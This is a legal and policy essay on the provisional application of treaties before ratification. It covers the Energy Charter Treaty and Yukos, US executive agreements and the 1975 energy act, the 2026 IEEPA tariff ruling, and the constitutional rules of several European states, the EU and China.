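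Such a long period is understandable in an energy treaty, because an investor cannot move an oilfield or pipeline when the host government changes its mind. But a state that regards provisional application as a trial may not expect to take on twenty more years of duties. The negotiators let states listed in an annex avoid this rule. According to the Hague District Court, the limitation clause also continues to apply after a state leaves, so a provision that national law had excluded from provisional application would not become binding then.

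### What negotiators could settle in advance

Russia signed the treaty in December 1994, but the Dutch courts did not finally decide until November 2021 whether its signature committed it to arbitration. Clearer drafting could have avoided much of that argument.

Article 45 did not specify who would decide whether a conflict with national law existed. Arbitrators decided first, and then Dutch judges had to interpret Russian statutes using expert reports that Russia had supplied. The tribunal in the Georgian case placed the burden of proof on the state, while the Hague District Court required the investors to show that the arbitrators had jurisdiction.

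A treaty could require each government to list the provisions it cannot yet apply and the laws that prevent it from doing so, and could make every other provision binding. The Netherlands did something similar in 1986 when it excluded the liability rules from its provisional application of the Assistance Convention. A government might list too many provisions, but its partners would know this before they relied on it. The treaty could also let a body of member states review the lists, much as the IEA's governing board considered Austria and Turkey's declarations about their oil stocks.

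The list needs a deadline, preferably signature or a few weeks later. Russia did not invoke the limitation clause until the shareholders had begun arbitration, more than ten years after it signed. The treaty should also specify that only national laws in force on a set date count. The Yukos arbitrators chose the law at the time of signature, and Gazzini also thought only laws existing then should count. Without such a rule, a government could reduce its duties by passing a new law.

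The exit clause should specify which duties continue, who can rely on them and for how long. A duty to pay for help already received can continue until the state has paid. A duty to protect long-term investments may need to last for a fixed period, while a duty to share information could reasonably end when the state leaves.

### The case for a vague clause

To list reliably which articles of a new treaty conflict with its own law, a government has to compare every article with its constitution, statutes and regulations, which is difficult in the weeks after a shock. A general limitation clause lets it sign first and make the comparison later. The clause may also encourage a cautious government to provisionally apply most of a treaty when it would otherwise opt out entirely.

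Some indirect evidence suggests that signatories to the Energy Charter Treaty valued this freedom. The negotiators kept the word "regulations" in Article 45 even though the chairman of their legal advisory committee had warned that it would let minor rules become an excuse for not applying the treaty, even where governments could easily change them. Several governments had stressed the need for transparency about who would rely on the clause, but the final text did not require states to give notice.

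The clause was also more attractive than the opt-out, because a state that opted out lost the benefits of provisional application. Article 45(1) imposed no such penalty on a state that relied on a conflict with its own law. This may have made signing easier, but it also gave governments a reason to keep quiet about conflicts.

A stricter clause might not have kept any state from signing, since a worried government could always have opted out of provisional application. Russia probably did not need the vague wording to sign. Its government told parliament that it had made no opt-out declaration because provisional application was compatible with Russian law.

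A vague clause is easier to defend when the duties are modest and only governments can enforce them. IEA members could handle gaps in one another's legislation by asking questions and granting extensions. The Energy Charter Treaty gave private companies a right to damages, so they had a strong reason to litigate wording the negotiators had left unclear.

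## United States law: what a president can accept without the Senate

The Yukos dispute depended on what Russian law had let the government apply before ratification. American law raises a similar difficulty, but the argument is usually about who must approve an agreement. The Constitution describes one procedure, in which the president makes a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it.

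The United States joined the International Energy Program without a Senate ratification vote, and it has made most of its international agreements the same way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited a count of more than 18,500 executive agreements compared with 1,100 ratified treaties at the time of the 2015 Paris climate talks.

The distinction between executive agreements and Senate-approved treaties exists only in American law. Both bind the United States equally under international law, and both count as treaties under the Vienna Convention.

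### Four kinds of authority

Without a Senate treaty vote, a president can base an agreement on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The Congressional Research Service report *International Law and Agreements* describes agreements that the executive makes with Congress's approval through the normal legislative process. These need a majority in each house, although senators can usually delay a bill until 60 of them vote to end debate. Congress can also authorize agreements in advance. The Center for American Progress (2015), which was defending the planned climate agreement, counts the Senate's consent to an earlier treaty as another possible basis.

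| Basis | Who has approved it | What it can support | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in the constitutional sense | Two-thirds of the senators present | Almost any subject of international concern, though spending still needs an act of Congress | In practice the president, by giving notice; Congress can override its effect at home |
| Agreement that Congress authorises or approves | Majorities in both houses | Anything within Congress's powers, including trade and taxes | Usually the president, though this is less settled; any statute stays in force until Congress repeals it |
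| Agreement under an existing treaty | The Senate, when it approved the earlier treaty | Measures within the scope of the earlier treaty | The president, by giving notice; Congress can override its effect at home |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | Nobody else | Matters such as recognising governments, settling claims and military communications | Any later president, by giving notice; Congress can override its effect at home |

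In law, a president can usually leave either a treaty or an executive agreement, so a Senate vote gives an agreement only limited protection. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979 without asking the Senate. Members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power to do so.

The president's own authority is the fastest and narrowest basis for an agreement. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government and, in the same deal, accepted its claims to certain assets in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *United States v. Belmont* (1937), even against New York State law. But according to the Congressional Research Service (2001), a president cannot use such an agreement to change customs duties unless Congress has delegated that power. In one case it cites, a federal appeals court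 refused in 1953 to enforce a 1948 agreement with Canada on potato imports against an importer, because only Congress could regulate foreign commerce.

### How the United States joined the oil programme

The Ford administration signed the IEP Agreement in November 1974, applied it provisionally and never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. Joining an international organisation in this way was not unusual. Plischke, a political scientist, examined nearly 150 organisations with which the United States had been affiliated since 1945. He found that the country had joined through both treaties and executive agreements, and that Congress had cooperated with few exceptions.

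The president's exact authority is harder to identify. It would have been difficult to derive a duty to share American oil from the Senate's consent to an existing treaty. The OECD council did create the IEA under the OECD's founding convention, which the Senate had approved in 1961. But the Senate had attached a statement that its consent gave the executive no new power to bind the country in substantive matters.

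The Energy Policy and Conservation Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 94-163*, 1975) gave the president the powers needed to carry out the programme. Section 255, however, ruled out treating those provisions as "advice and consent, ratification, endorsement, or other form of congressional approval" of the programme's specific terms. The president therefore seems to have made the international promise largely on his own authority, using powers from Congress to keep it.

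This division let members of Congress vote for emergency powers without defending every formula in the agreement, and the powers needed only a majority to pass. But if Congress had later repealed them, the United States would still have owed oil to the other members, and the president could not have ordered companies to supply it.

The timing of US consent depended on legislation. According to the IEA, members in practice needed their implementing measures in place before they gave formal consent. American governments generally do the same with treaties, delaying ratification until Congress has passed any legislation the treaty requires. The energy act became law on 22 December 1975. The United States consented to be bound 18 days later, which brought the agreement into force.

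For the thirteen months before the act, the limitation clause in Article 68 had excused the government from obligations it lacked the power to carry out. The administration was open about the commitment during this period. In March 1975, *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975) carried a statement by Assistant Secretary Thomas Enders on American obligations as a member of the agency.

### Oil, competitors and company data

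Section 251 of the act let the president order oil producers, refiners, carriers and storage firms under American jurisdiction to take the steps necessary for international oil sharing. The power extended to oil they controlled that was bound for another country, so the president could redirect a cargo that had never been near the United States. The section also overrode two statutory export restrictions that could have stopped American oil from leaving.

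Before a rule could take effect, the president had to send it to Congress with a finding that American obligations under the programme required it. No rule could remain in effect more than twelve months after it was sent. The act also made this rule-making power the only authority for ordering companies to allocate oil abroad under the programme, so a president could not avoid these conditions by relying on a broader power.

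Oil sharing also needed the companies' cooperation. Competitors would have to exchange information about supplies and agree on who would deliver what to whom, which American prosecutors might ordinarily treat as an illegal cartel.

Section 252 gave the companies a defence against antitrust claims if they followed an approved procedure:

- The Attorney General had to approve each agreement or plan, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, and could revoke it at any time.
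- A full-time federal employee had to attend every meeting held to develop or carry out a plan, and the participants had to keep a full record.
- A company that was sued had to prove that it had complied. If the other side alleged that the company had meant to injure competition, the other side had to prove it.

The act also gave companies a defence against claims for breach of contract when sharing oil in an emergency was the main cause of the breach. A refiner that diverted a customer's cargo to the Netherlands could otherwise have had to pay damages.

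These antitrust procedures took effect 90 days after the act, in March 1976, two months after the agreement had entered into force. According to a document in the Ford Library, Congress had arranged temporary cover through parallel procedures for the programme in the Defense Production Act, which were to be replaced once the energy act passed. The energy act's antitrust section was due to expire on 30 June 1979.

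Congress later extended the defence and sometimes changed it. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) gave notice of changes to the oil companies' agreement after one such revision. An amended version of the defence remains in the U.S. Code. An agreement that depends on private firms evidently needs Congress to keep renewing and updating the law for as long as the agreement lasts.

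Section 254 let the government send company information to the IEA, generally after combining it so that nobody could identify the firm. During an emergency, it could send more detailed data. The president had to check whether other members were supplying their own data, and could withhold American data if sharing it would harm competition or national security.

### The broad view and the narrow view

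Congress was debating this kind of agreement while the oil programme was starting. In 1976 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on a resolution under which agreements involving "significant political, military, or economic commitments" should go to the Senate as treaties. Under that test, a promise to share oil in a shortage would surely have needed a two-thirds vote. The resolution expressed only the sense of the Senate, so it could not have bound a president.

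Supporters of the narrow view can point to the Constitution's text, which gives the president no separate power to make agreements without the Senate. They can also point to the purpose of the two-thirds rule, which protects very little if a president can call a treaty something else whenever 34 senators are likely to object.

The executive branch relied on history and the courts to justify making agreements without the Senate. One paper from the period in the Ford Library cites an estimate that presidents concluded more than 1,300 such agreements between 1789 and 1939. Another document there cites *Belmont* and points out that a Senate subcommittee had itself recognised agreements other than treaties. The executive branch still accepted that an agreement needs a constitutional source of authority and that some subjects belong in treaties.

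The two sides were therefore closer on principle than their rhetoric suggests. They disagreed mainly about who decides whether a commitment is important enough to require a treaty. In practice the president decides, because the president signs first and courts seldom intervene.

The narrow view seems strongest when an agreement commits the country to spend money, regulate companies or change private rights, since a president cannot do these things alone. The broad view is easier to accept for the exchange of warnings between governments. In 1971, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of certain accidents that could detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement took effect on signature, without a Senate vote.

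### What Congress has to learn, and when

Congress has had more success in demanding information. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which followed Senate investigations of secret military commitments, required the State Department to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force.

Congress strengthened the act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. Each month, the department must now report the agreements that the government signed or concluded in the previous month, supply their texts and describe the legal authority for each one. If it relies on the president's constitutional powers, it must explain why. The duty also covers significant non-binding arrangements, which governments sometimes use when a binding agreement would be too slow or too controversial. The department must generally publish the text of a binding agreement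 within 120 days after it enters into force.

These rules do not give Congress a veto. If a president signs an agreement that applies provisionally from the same day, the obligations can begin several weeks before the report reaches Congress. Members can still challenge the legal authority stated in the report, and they can refuse to provide money or legislation.

### The nuclear conventions went to the Senate

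The Reagan administration chose the slower procedure for the two conventions of 1986, obtaining the Senate's approval before ratifying them in September 1988.

The Assistance Convention's provisions on immunity, tax and liability could affect private claims in American courts, which was a good reason to seek Senate approval. The duty to notify was closer to the 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union. The president could probably have accepted that duty alone, or applied it provisionally as Britain and West Germany did.

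The administration may have preferred to keep the two conventions together, and waiting did little visible harm because no serious American accident occurred in the meantime. The administration's choice of procedure caused the two-year delay at least as much as any constitutional obstacle did.

### Four years in the seabed regime

The 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining is the clearest example of a treaty that the United States applied provisionally but never ratified. The United States had refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, largely because of its mining rules. The 1994 agreement changed those rules to meet many American objections.

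The United States signed the 1994 agreement on Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea on 29 July 1994 and began to apply it provisionally on 16 November. Between those dates, President Clinton sent both the agreement and the convention to the Senate. Republicans then won control of the Senate, and Jesse Helms, who opposed the convention, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee did not act on the treaties.

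Provisional application let the United States take part in the new International Seabed Authority while the Authority was settling its first rules and budgets. After the 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining entered into force for other states in 1996, the United States stayed on as a provisional member until 16 November 1998, the last date the agreement allowed. It has never ratified the agreement or the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

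The constitutional objection was that the president had put part of the package into effect without waiting for the Senate to vote, even though submitting it as a treaty conceded that it needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The country took on international duties for four years under an arrangement that the Senate never approved.

The administration could reasonably answer that the agreement allowed each state to apply it provisionally in accordance with its own laws, and that an American statute of 1980 already regulated seabed mining by American companies. The Senate could still reject ratification. Taking part early also allowed the United States to protect its interests before other countries had settled the rules.

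The United States described its general principle in a November 2013 statement, which is included in a United Nations collection of state practice. It said that it first examines whether domestic law allows it to implement a provision before entry into force, and that it agrees to provisional application "only consistent with our domestic law".

This better answers whether a president can carry out an agreement's duties than whether the president can accept them. A president may have the legal power to do something, such as send data abroad, without having the power to promise other countries that the United States will keep doing it. Provisional application is an international commitment, so it needs its own constitutional basis. No court ruled on whether it had one in the seabed case, but a basis was arguable because the immediate duties were modest and mostly concerned participation in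 an organisation. That basis would have been much weaker if the agreement had required new taxes or new controls on companies.

### Commitments that American courts will not enforce

Senate approval does not always make a treaty enforceable at home. Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land* traces the distinction between self-executing and non-self-executing treaties to Chief Justice John Marshall in 1829.

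*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that a treaty gave him the right to contact the Mexican consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of other Mexicans in the same position. President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to comply.

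The Supreme Court accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally but held that Texas did not have to obey it. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the justices read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches. They also held that the president could not by himself turn a non-self-executing obligation into domestic law, which was a task for Congress. Congress did not act in time, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

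A president who accepts an emergency treaty could face the same problem even after winning the Senate vote, if carrying out the treaty depends on state governments or private companies.

Another difficulty arises when a treaty body later adopts new rules. The Montreal Protocol banned most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, but let its parties agree on exemptions for critical uses. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more methyl bromide than the parties' decisions permitted.

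The federal appeals court in Washington held that those decisions were international political commitments and that American courts could not enforce them as law. The judges thought that enforcing them would raise serious constitutional questions, because an international meeting would in effect be writing American regulations after the Senate and Congress had finished their work. The ruling does not bind other appeals courts, and it partly concerned the wording of the Clean Air Act. But if negotiators agree on a short treaty quickly and leave the details to a governing board, American courts may refuse to enforce the board's decisions.

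Congress anticipated this problem in the 1975 energy act. The act defined the energy programme as the agreement signed in November 1974, plus amendments that added new members or made technical corrections. If the governing board had substantially increased the sharing duties, the president could not have assumed that section 251 covered the increase.

### Emergency powers and the tariff ruling

A president without a specific statute may turn to a general emergency law. The most important is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use it to block property, prohibit transactions and "regulate" imports.

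A president has used IEEPA to carry out an international agreement before. In January 1981 the United States and Iran agreed on terms for releasing American hostages. The president had to free Iranian assets and stop lawsuits against Iran in American courts, so that an international tribunal could hear the claims. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorised the measures on assets. It held that IEEPA did not authorise suspending the lawsuits, but upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted presidential settlements of claims.

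President Trump claimed much broader authority in 2025, when he declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner, and used them as leverage in trade negotiations. The government told the Supreme Court that agreements reached in reliance on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the government could not identify any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax.

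The six disagreed about how far the reasoning should extend. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great economic or political significance. They rejected an exception for emergencies and, at least where tariffs are concerned, one for foreign affairs. The other three thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

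Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress often gives presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs, and that courts should not demand the same precision there as in domestic policy. He cited *Dames & Moore*, where the Court upheld a major step that Congress had not specifically authorised. By his count, six justices would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, so whether it applies there remains open.

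The ruling therefore leaves room for emergency statutes to support an international agreement. The majority declined to define the full scope of "regulate", and noted that presidents had regularly used IEEPA to block imports and prohibit dealings with particular groups. A president could probably still enforce an agreement by stopping specified transactions. Reading an unfamiliar and far-reaching power into general words would be much riskier. The 1975 energy act avoided that risk because Congress named the programme, the companies and the action that the president could order.

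The decision also cast doubt on agreements that relied on the tariffs. Kavanaugh warned of uncertainty for trade deals with countries including China, Britain and Japan. Wiseman (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked*, that the government had to refund the duties. The president first imposed a 10 per cent tariff under a 1974 trade law, but that power lasts only 150 days unless Congress extends it, and the tariff was due to expire on 24 July.

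The administration then turned to a part of the same law that requires an investigation of unfair trade practices. In June it proposed tariffs on sixty economies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?* (2026). In July it imposed duties of 10 to 12.5 per cent on sixty trading partners, and it was planning more over industrial subsidies by late November, according to Main Street Independent's *Trump administration plans second tariff step over industrial subsidies* (2026). The president thus recovered much of the lost leverage within five months, but under laws with procedures and limits that IEEPA had not seemed to impose.

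## Limits in European and Chinese law

In practice, an American president decides which agreements go to the Senate. Most European governments have less freedom because a constitution or statute lists the treaties that parliament must approve. These lists mainly concern ratification, and governments differ in how freely they can start applying a treaty before parliament votes.

Few countries forbid provisional application outright. *Fourth report on the provisional application of treaties* (Gómez-Robledo, 2016) cites a survey of the Council of Europe's 47 member states and five observers, which found that five prohibited it by law. But governments that are allowed to use it often don't. For example, Serbia told Gómez-Robledo that only three of the 468 treaties it had signed in four years provided for it.

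### Germany: the legislation has to come first

Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires a federal law to approve any treaty that regulates the country's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation. The government can negotiate and sign such a treaty before that law is passed. According to a research note from the Bundestag (2017), parliament cannot object while negotiations continue. It can block the treaty afterwards, because the federal president will not send Germany's formal acceptance to the other states without parliament's approval.

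The United Nations' *Germany* contains the German government's statements to the UN General Assembly's legal committee about provisional application. According to these statements, if a treaty requires Germany to pass or change a law, Germany cannot apply it provisionally until the legislature has acted. The same might be true if the treaty needs money that parliament has to approve. In 2021 the government called this a typical constitutional requirement in countries that must turn treaties into national law before they take effect at home.

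A German government in Varland's position could therefore agree to report outbreaks at once, but it would have to either leave out the duty to release privately owned vaccine or get a law passed first. The German rule requires the government to look for such conflicts before it agrees, whereas a limitation clause does not.

Germany supports provisional application in principle, saying that it builds confidence between states, encourages them to ratify and gives them time to prepare. But *Germany's position and practice on provisional application of treaties* (German Practice in International Law, 2021) reports that the government looks for urgency before using it and that most of Germany's bilateral agreements have no clause providing for it.

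These conditions protect parliament's control of legislation and money better than its say over foreign policy. A treaty can be politically important and still require no new law or spending. Parliament would have to approve such a treaty before ratification, but the conditions Germany has described would not clearly stop the government from applying it in the meantime.

### France: an exception for minor agreements

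France is more restrictive. Article 53 of its constitution requires an act of parliament for several kinds of treaty, including those that concern peace, trade or international organisation, commit public money, or change matters governed by statute. In a report to the National Assembly, *Rapport d’information sur la mise en application des lois autorisant la ratification*, Fuchs and Taché (2026) estimate that France concludes about a hundred agreements a year and sends about a quarter of them to parliament.

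Under the last sentence of Article 53, the listed treaties take effect only after ratification or approval. Read strictly, this requirement rules out provisional application for all of them. It also rules out definitive signature, since an agreement can enter into force on signature only if it falls outside the article.

A French government circular of 30 May 1997 seems slightly more permissive. Alabrune (2017), then legal director of the French foreign ministry, quoted it to the UN in *Report of the International Law Commission on work in its sixty-ninth session*. The circular allows provisional application where particular circumstances justify it, but prohibits it "when the agreement may affect the rights and obligations of individuals" and when entry into force requires parliament's authorisation. It is not entirely clear whether either condition is enough to prohibit provisional application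 or both must be present. If both must be present, a French government could perhaps start exchanging accident warnings before a treaty enters into force, but it could not yet grant foreign helpers immunity from lawsuits.

Alabrune also wanted the International Law Commission to be slower to infer that states had agreed to provisional application. The Commission's draft commentary had suggested that signatories of the nuclear test-ban treaty might have agreed to it implicitly through the resolution that set up the treaty's preparatory body. He objected that such an agreement raises questions of constitutional law and that nobody should readily presume one. France would therefore prefer an express clause to a vague resolution adopted in a hurry.

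### The Netherlands: permission with conditions

The Dutch constitution also requires parliament's approval before a treaty binds the country, but the 1994 Kingdom Act on the Approval and Publication of Treaties makes an exception for provisional application. The government explained these rules to the International Law Commission in 2016, in the United Nations' *The Netherlands (Kingdom of)*.

Under section 15 of the act, the government may apply a treaty provisionally if the interests of the Kingdom require it. It has to show that these interests outweigh parliament's interest in voting first. It may not provisionally apply any treaty that conflicts with the constitution, or any provision that conflicts with a statute.

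The ban on conflicts with statutes matters more in the Netherlands than it would in Britain, because Article 94 of the Dutch constitution gives treaty provisions that bind everyone priority over conflicting statutes (NUS Centre for International Law, *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice*, 2012). Without the ban, a minister could override an act of parliament by signing a treaty and applying it immediately.

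The government must notify parliament without delay and promptly submit a bill to approve the treaty. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, checks whether the government has done so and whether it has given specific reasons for not waiting for approval. In one case the council considered almost two months between signature and notification too long. If the provisions bind everyone, the government must also publish them before they apply. They normally take effect on the first day of the second month after publication, though the foreign minister can shorten the wait to one day.

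The Dutch government has since described a stricter test, saying that provisional application must be in the Kingdom's interest "due to exceptional circumstances of a compelling nature". In the same reply, dated 1 September 2026 and included in the Council of Europe's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), it also listed treaties that need no parliamentary approval, such as those that last no more than a year and involve no substantial spending. Such a treaty can enter into force on signature if it needs no implementing legislation. A short agreement could therefore bind the Netherlands fully from the first day, but within the year the government would have to replace it or ask parliament to approve a longer one.

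Other treaties can pass without a debate. Parliament tacitly approves a treaty unless a fifth of the members of either chamber, or the representative of a Caribbean country the treaty concerns, asks for a formal vote within 30 days. The government does not use this procedure for treaties that need legislation or that it expects members to want to debate, so it would be little help with a contentious emergency agreement.

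If the Dutch government broke these rules, the other states could probably still hold it to its promise to apply a treaty provisionally. The government told parliament in the 1980s that failing to follow constitutional procedure would not invalidate such an international obligation.

### Switzerland: six months to go to parliament

Swiss law sets a deadline for provisional application, introduced by parliament after a dispute over air traffic. In October 2001 Switzerland and Germany signed a treaty on flights over southern Germany to and from Zurich airport, and the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to apply it provisionally. Parliament rejected the treaty in March 2003. Provisional application ended on 28 March, when the government notified Germany.

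According to Switzerland's account in the United Nations collection, members of parliament feared that early application could create a situation "from which it is difficult to return". Since 1 April 2005, the Swiss government has needed both an essential national interest and particular urgency to provisionally apply a treaty that requires parliament's approval. Either had been enough until the airport dispute. The government must also consult the responsible parliamentary committees first, and provisional application ends if the government does not submit the treaty to parliament within six months.

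The duty to consult turned out to be weak. In March 2010 the government provisionally applied an agreement to give the American tax authorities information about clients of the bank UBS, although the committees had advised against it. Parliament later approved the agreement but demanded a veto. The government offered one that would require a two-thirds majority in the committees of both chambers. The current law, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997), requires the government to refrain if both committees are opposed, with no two-thirds threshold. *Vorläufige Anwendung völkerrechtlicher Verträge* (Sidler, 2016), a presentation by an official of the Swiss justice ministry, gives the same rule.

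Before parliament adopted the six-month limit, the Swiss government pointed out a flaw in it. A government that misses the deadline but still wants to ratify cannot use the ordinary exit under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, because that requires renouncing ratification. Unless the treaty allows a temporary stop or the other parties agree to one, Swiss law could end an obligation that Switzerland still owes to other states. The government suggested accepting provisional application only in treaties that let each side end it unilaterally, though it thought this would make negotiations harder.

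When the Swiss account was written, the government had never missed the deadline and was provisionally applying fewer than six new treaties a year. The deadline controls only how soon parliament receives a treaty, so a slow parliament could leave provisional application running for years.

### The United Kingdom: a check that starts at ratification

The British government has the most freedom of any discussed here. In 1986 no statute governed treaty ratification. The Hansard Society's *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications* describes the Ponsonby rule, a practice dating from 1924 under which governments showed Parliament a signed treaty 21 days before ratifying it. The rule did not stop the government from applying the nuclear conventions provisionally on the day it signed them.

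The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* turned the practice into law. A minister must lay the treaty before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days, during which either House can resolve against ratification. According to the UK Parliament guide to procedure, the government can override the Lords by giving its reasons. If the Commons objects, the government's statement of reasons starts another 21 days, and the Commons can block ratification again each time by voting against it.

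In exceptional cases, Section 22 lets a minister ratify a treaty first and then, as soon as practicable, lay it before Parliament with an explanation (*Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*, 2010). According to the UK Parliament's *Ministerial statement under Section 22 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act*, the law does not define exceptional circumstances, and the only restriction is that ministers cannot use the power once either House has voted against the treaty.

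A government does not need this exception to apply a treaty provisionally. The act defines ratification as depositing or delivering an instrument of ratification, accession, approval or acceptance, or a notice that domestic procedures are complete. Provisional application is none of these, so it can begin before the 21 days have passed. A definitive signature also seems to fall outside the definition.

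Ministers still need Parliament when a treaty requires a change in domestic law, but Parliament can act quickly. It passed the act implementing the trade and cooperation agreement with the EU in one day, 30 December 2020, two days before provisional application began. The International Law Commission notes that Britain also provisionally applied treaties with the EU on classified information and nuclear cooperation from 1 January 2021, and that it did the same with several agreements with other countries as it left the EU.

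Many British parliamentarians think the 2010 act is too weak even for ordinary treaties. A House of Lords committee said it was not sufficient for holding the government to account, according to Wired-Gov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025). In a debate the following March, one speaker said it was "frankly impossible" to examine a significant treaty in depth within 21 days (Parallel Parliament, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026). According to an opinion article in PoliticsHome, there has been only one parliamentary vote against a treaty under the act. Extending the 21-day period would not help with provisional application unless Parliament also changed the law to cover it.

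### How the European Union starts early

The EU can make treaties in its own name. Under Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, where ministers of the member states vote, authorises the signing of a treaty and, "if necessary, its provisional application before entry into force". The Council acts on a proposal from the negotiator, usually the European Commission. It normally decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of the member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, but some agreements require unanimity.

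The European Parliament must consent before the EU concludes most important agreements, but Article 218(5) gives it no vote on provisional application. For major trade agreements, the Council and Commission have generally waited for Parliament's consent anyway, a practice that later came into dispute over the Mercosur agreement.

The EU can act only within the powers its member states have given it. It alone has power over trade policy, but it shares power over some other subjects with the member states and has none over others. If a treaty includes matters on which the member states have kept power or are exercising shared power themselves, they usually sign it alongside the EU as a "mixed" agreement. Each member state must then ratify it under its own constitution.

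In a mixed agreement, the EU provisionally applies only the parts within its own competence. The Dutch government told the International Law Commission that these parts also bind the Netherlands as a member state, and that in practice they make up the vast majority of provisions. National limits on provisional application therefore do not prevent the EU part from taking effect provisionally. France, for example, can have to apply most of a trade agreement before its parliament has voted, despite its own rule.

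The line between the EU's part of an agreement and the member states' part can be hard to draw. When the EU and its members share power over a subject, the EU can often act on it if enough governments agree, so where the line falls is partly a political choice. According to a French government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, member states and the Commission debated bitterly over how much of the EU's agreement with Canada to apply provisionally.

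### The trade agreement with Canada

The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) removes almost all tariffs between Canada and the EU. It also sets rules on services, public contracts and investment, and provides for a permanent tribunal where investors can bring claims against governments. The two sides signed it on 30 October 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia delayed Belgium's signature.

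Opponents in Germany asked the Federal Constitutional Court for an emergency order to stop the government from voting for signature and provisional application. In its judgment of 13 October 2016, the court refused. It reasoned that if it blocked the agreement and later found it constitutional, it would have done serious damage to the EU's trade policy and to Europe's reliability as a partner. But it allowed the German government to vote in favour only on three conditions:

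- Provisional application had to be limited to matters that were beyond doubt within the EU's powers.
- Decisions of the joint committee set up by the agreement, which could affect member states' obligations, needed sufficient democratic backing. The court suggested that the Council could agree its position in the committee unanimously.
- Germany had to be able to end provisional application unilaterally.

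The Council's decision on provisional application left out the investment tribunal and the rules on portfolio investment, meaning holdings such as shares that give no control over a company. A provision of this kind had caused years of litigation in the Yukos case. The Council also declared that the EU's position in the joint committee on matters within member states' powers would require common accord. Germany and Austria declared that, as parties in their own right, they could use the agreement's termination clause.

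It is less clear how well the third condition would work in practice. Germany cannot easily stop applying an EU tariff while the rest of the customs union still applies it, and its declaration says the necessary steps would follow EU procedures. Under a separate Council statement, provisional application will end if a country's ratification fails "permanently and definitively" and its government formally notifies the EU. A government that wants to keep the agreement can therefore withhold the notice even if its parliament has voted against ratification.

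The German court again refused to intervene in December 2016, and the European Parliament consented to the agreement in February 2017. In *Decision no. 2017-749 DC of 31 July 2017* (2017), France's Conseil constitutionnel found that the country could ratify the agreement without amending its constitution. Provisional application began on 21 September 2017. The German court dismissed the remaining challenges to provisional application in February 2022, and the German parliament approved the agreement that December.

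Cyprus's parliament rejected CETA in July 2020 and the French Senate did so in March 2024, but neither government sent the notice needed to start ending provisional application. At the beginning of 2025, more than seven years after provisional application began, ten of the EU's 27 member states had not ratified the agreement. CETA cannot enter fully into force until all of them have, so its investment tribunal cannot start work, although companies already trade under the new tariffs.

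### China: who would decide

China's constitution gives the State Council, the central government, the power to conclude treaties with other countries. It leaves the decision whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements" to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions.

A 1990 Chinese law on the procedure for concluding treaties requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to decide whether to ratify certain treaties. These include political treaties, agreements on territory and borders, extradition treaties, any treaty that conflicts with Chinese legislation, and any treaty that the parties have agreed needs ratification. The State Council can approve many other agreements itself, and the least important need only be filed with it after signature.

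The 1990 law contains no separate procedure for provisional application. The State Council could most easily agree to apply an agreement early if it has the power to approve that agreement. If the government alone applied a treaty early and the treaty conflicted with a statute, it would be acting ahead of a decision that belongs to the Standing Committee. This is an inference from how the law divides these powers, and Chinese officials may read the law differently.

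In 2022 the State Council issued more detailed measures on treaty-making, which took effect on 1 January 2023. They regulate how ministries prepare, negotiate, sign and submit treaties, with the foreign ministry coordinating the work. As administrative rules, they rank below the constitution and the 1990 law, so although they can specify whose permission a ministry needs, they cannot transfer the Standing Committee's powers to the government.

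China's clearest precedent dates from September 1986, when it accepted provisional application of both nuclear conventions. The constitutional division of powers already existed, so the government evidently thought it could accept such duties before ratification. But the precedent is older than the 1990 law, and the duties were light. The United Nations' *Materials on the Provisional Application of Treaties* (2023) has 48 entries on state practice but none for China or France, so it does not include China's own explanation.

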